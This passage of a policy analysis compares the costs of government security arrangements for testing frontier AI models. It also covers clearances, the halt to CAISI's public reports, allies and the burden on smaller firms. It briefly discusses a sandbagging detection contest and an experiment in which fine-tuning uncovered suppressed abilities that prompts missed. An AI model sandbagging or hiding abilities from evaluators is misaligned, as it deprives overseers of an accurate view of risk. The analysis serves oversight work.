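The overhead is the extra staff time that security takes, such as the time testers spend waiting for an escort or for someone to read their results before the results leave the building.

If the agency takes custody of the model and does four tests a year, its yearly fixed costs might be:

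- Room: 2,000 square feet × $1,000 = $2,000,000, or $200,000 a year over ten years
- Isolated machines: 32 accelerators × $50,000, including servers and networking = $1,600,000, or $400,000 a year over four years
- Guards: one post, staffed at all hours, 8,760 hours × $75 = $657,000
- Three security staff: 3 × $220,000 = $660,000

The total is $1,917,000. The price per square foot comes from a published estimate, and the other figures are assumptions. The machines count as a security cost because the testers would use the developer's machines under the other two arrangements.

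Forty tests a year would need a bigger facility. On average, 40 × 30 ÷ 365, or about 3.3, would be running at once, so the agency would need room and machines for four. A larger building might cost only $500 per square foot, so 8,000 square feet would cost $400,000 a year, and the machines would cost $1.6 million a year. If the same guards and security staff could handle the extra tests, the total would be $3,317,000 a year.

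We assume that the agency needs half of one security officer's time to run four tests a year through the remote interface, and one full-time officer to run 40. For work at the developer's site, we assume it needs one officer for four tests and two for 40. We assume overheads of 5% for the interface, 25% for the developer's site and 50% for custody.

| | Remote interface | Developer's site | Government custody |
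|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fixed cost, 4 evaluations | $110,000 | $220,000 | $1,917,000 |
| Yearly fixed cost, 40 evaluations | $220,000 | $440,000 | $3,317,000 |
| Cost per evaluation at 4 a year | $138,000 | $186,000 | $637,000 |
| Part due to security | $33,000 | $81,000 | $532,000 |
| Cost per evaluation at 40 a year | $116,000 | $142,000 | $240,000 |
| Part due to security | $11,000 | $37,000 | $135,000 |

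Under custody, security makes up more than 80% of the total cost at four tests a year. Running ten times as many tests cuts the security cost per test by about three-quarters, but each test still costs more than twice what it would without security.

Forty custody tests would cost $9.6 million, nearly all of CAISI's $10 million budget, while 40 interface tests would cost $4.6 million. CAISI did 40 evaluations in the two and a half years to May 2026, or about 16 a year, which is between the two examples. Jay Obernolte, the California congressman behind the FRONTIER Act, thinks CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). That budget would cover 40 custody tests.

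Sharing a facility would also reduce the cost. If a national laboratory already had a suitable room and guards, the fixed cost for four tests would fall to $1,060,000 and each test would cost about $423,000, a third less. MITRE recommends that defence agencies share secure rooms more often and accept one another's accreditations, because the current system creates redundant facilities.

These figures cover only the government's costs. When testers use an interface or visit the developer, the developer provides the machines and the engineers who help them, so these arrangements save the country less money than they save the agency.

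### Fewer testers and no second opinion

With rare exceptions, only American citizens can get a security clearance. That excludes many of the people who know most about frontier models, including some who built them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the export-control order of June 2026 barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An agency that tests models under similar rules couldn't ask those employees to explain a strange result.

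Independent testing companies with foreign investors face a further obstacle. A company must pass a government review of foreign ownership before it can do classified work, and MITRE reports that this review commonly takes 40 weeks or more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* cites a survey of more than 800 companies in which 44% ranked access to classified settings as the greatest barrier to working with the government. The federation says building a classified facility takes years and is often too expensive for small firms and universities, where many independent AI testers work.

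It proposed letting such groups share secure rooms run by a third party. Congress ordered a similar pilot programme in December 2024, according to the text of the law on CustomsMobile. Shared rooms would let more researchers take part in classified tests, although each researcher would still need a clearance.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating a test, and tests of AI models can be badly wrong. In the sandbagging contest that Taylor and colleagues ran, the testers at first judged that all three honest models were hiding their abilities. The researchers could identify the mistake because one team had built the models and knew which ones were sandbagging. No one knows this about a real frontier model, so the best check is for a second group to repeat the work.

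The agency could limit this loss in two ways. It could publish its method and overall score while keeping the dangerous questions secret, so that others could try the method on a public model. It could also have a second cleared team, from another agency, repeat a sample of the classified tests. In the cost example, repeating a tenth of the work would add roughly $16,000 to each custody test if the second team used the same room and machines.

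### The halt to CAISI's public reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after the executive order on early access, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The pause was to last while the government implemented the order, and CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally.

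A later Associated Press article, which ABC News carried on 8 November, supports the story. It reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. By then the testing framework, the main product of the executive order, had been ready for three months, so the original reason for a pause had become less convincing.

Some of the silence is due to security concerns. According to Gizmodo's summary, officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A report that explained how to misuse a model in these ways would be dangerous, and one that described a company's unreleased safeguards could break a promise of confidentiality.

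But CAISI had also published reviews of DeepSeek's freely downloadable models, and these exposed no American company's secrets. In a letter on 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd argued that the reviews had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. Budd is a Republican who supports the NSA's role in testing. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Secretary why CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. There is no obvious security reason to withhold those findings.

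The halt therefore shouldn't be blamed entirely on protecting secrets. It looks partly like a choice about who controls what the public is told. The Associated Press also reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might alter or tone down the findings to please the industry. Others thought closer ties to the White House might bring the center more money. Without published reports, outsiders can't tell whether the critics are right.

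A test is also worth less if its results stay inside the government, because the agency pays the same amount to inform far fewer people. A hospital choosing between two models can use a public report on their weaknesses, and so can a researcher designing a better test.

### Allies and smaller companies

Rules that protect American models from foreign spies can also exclude friendly governments. The June export-control order made no exception for allies, and in September Britain's AISI did not take part in pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. AISI has about eight times the budget of CAISI, its American counterpart, so the United States risks losing the help of a partner that can afford much more testing.

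RUSI contrasts the classified threshold in the American executive order with the European Union's published rules. It argues that this secrecy and the sudden loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 will push other countries to build their own models or rely on models anyone can download, including Chinese ones. A group of companies including BAE Systems had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. If those countries succeed, American agencies will have more foreign models to worry about and less influence over how their makers test them.

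Security also takes a larger share of small developers' revenue. Suppose preparing for a government test costs any company $1 million, for lawyers, a secure room and staff to support the testers. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $5 billion a year, and 5% for one earning $20 million. MITRE found that small firms interested in defence work considered the security rules fragmented and costly, which deterred some from pursuing it and left the government more dependent on large contractors.

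Few small companies can build a model with hacking abilities advanced enough for the executive order to cover it, so the direct burden on them is probably light for now. A more immediate problem is that some companies have read the secret framework and others haven't. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its discussions. More than two dozen organisations warned in a letter that this could entrench the most powerful laboratories.

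Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that several smaller companies had joined Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at a meeting about the draft on 4 August, so the exclusion was not total. But companies that weren't there are at a disadvantage, as Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A developer that knows the rules can plan its launch around the 30-day window and prepare the right documents, while one that doesn't might discover in the week before launch that the government wants to see its model. Publishing the procedures while keeping the test questions classified would remove most of this disadvantage with almost no loss of security.

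### What the spending buys

Some of these costs pay for access that an agency couldn't get otherwise. Anthropic put a version of Claude in a top-secret environment so that nuclear weapons experts could test it, and OpenAI gave Los Alamos the weights of o3 on a classified network. Neither company would likely have sent a model to an ordinary government office. The tests of Claude show that an overseer in a secure facility can ask questions it couldn't safely ask through a public service. The Los Alamos case is weaker evidence, because the laboratory was a customer.

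Security also protects the access an agency already has. Some banks paused file sharing with the OCC after its breach, and developers in a voluntary programme could respond to a breach by leaving altogether.

Suppose an agency with custody of models spends another $500,000 a year on security, and this lowers its yearly risk of a serious breach from 10% to 4%. If a breach would end cooperation for a year and waste a $10 million budget, the expected saving is

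0.06 × $10,000,000 = $600,000

So the spending would pay for itself even if the thief took nothing valuable. Now suppose the thief would also get a model that cost $300 million to develop. The developer would still have its own copy, but if the theft cost it only a tenth of that amount, the expected saving would rise by

0.06 × $30,000,000 = $1,800,000

The percentages are invented, but the spending would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by only about 1.3 percentage points. An agency that has decided to take a copy of the weights therefore has good reason to protect it well. The calculation is a poor reason to take a copy in the first place, because an agency that uses the developer's interface avoids this risk to the weights without spending the $500,000.

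Spending on security builds trust only if developers know about it, but the American framework's confidentiality rules are secret. The agency could let a developer's security staff inspect the facility before the developer sends anything. This would take a few days and might do more for cooperation than another layer of shielding.

### Frequent tests and deep tests

Money spent on custody is money the agency can't spend on testing more models. Four custody tests a year cost about $2.55 million in the example. The same money would pay for 21 interface tests:

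$220,000 + 21 × $110,250 ≈ $2.54 million

Suppose that a serious problem is equally likely in each model. The expected number of problems found is the number of models tested, multiplied by the chance that a test finds a problem that is there. The 21 cheaper tests therefore find more problems if

chance with a cheap test ÷ chance with a deep test > 4 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.19

A cheap test only has to be about a fifth as good as a deep one. It is almost certainly that good at finding ordinary dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, because testers can find these by prompting a model with reduced safeguards. Frequent testing also finds problems sooner. If tests are evenly spaced, the average time from a problem appearing on a random day to the next test is 46 days with four tests a year and nine days with 21.

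With suppressed abilities, however, prompts can miss most of what tampering finds. In the main experiment by Che and colleagues, the best prompts raised an unlearned model's score by two percentage points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40. Points on a test aren't the same as a chance of detection, but the ratio of the two gains is 0.05, well below 0.19. Repeating the prompts on 21 models would mostly produce false reassurance.

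However, the agency can get the deeper result without custody. Fine-tuning worked about as well as any other attack in that experiment, and a developer can offer it through an interface. An interface test that includes fine-tuning could therefore find most of what a custody test would, at about the same cost as a shallow test. The agency would pay for custody only to hide its tests from the developer or to rerun them years later.

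The comparison also depends on how many important models come out each year. If there were only four, the agency would have little use for 21 cheap tests and could afford to examine each model thoroughly. But between June and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google launched at least five models that an overseer might have wanted to test: Mythos 5, GPT-5.6, Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1. An agency limited to four tests a year would have missed at least one of them, even if it had tested nothing in the other eight months.

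A mixture would suit that pace better. For the price of four custody tests, the agency could run 13 interface tests, then take its own set of isolated machines to the developers behind the two most worrying results:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 13 interface tests, including one security officer | $1,653,000 |
| Two investigations at developers' sites, including a second officer | $483,000 |
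| One set of isolated machines | $400,000 |
| Total | $2,536,000 |

The two investigations could include fine-tuning that the developer can't watch, and the drives that hold the weights would never leave the developer's building.
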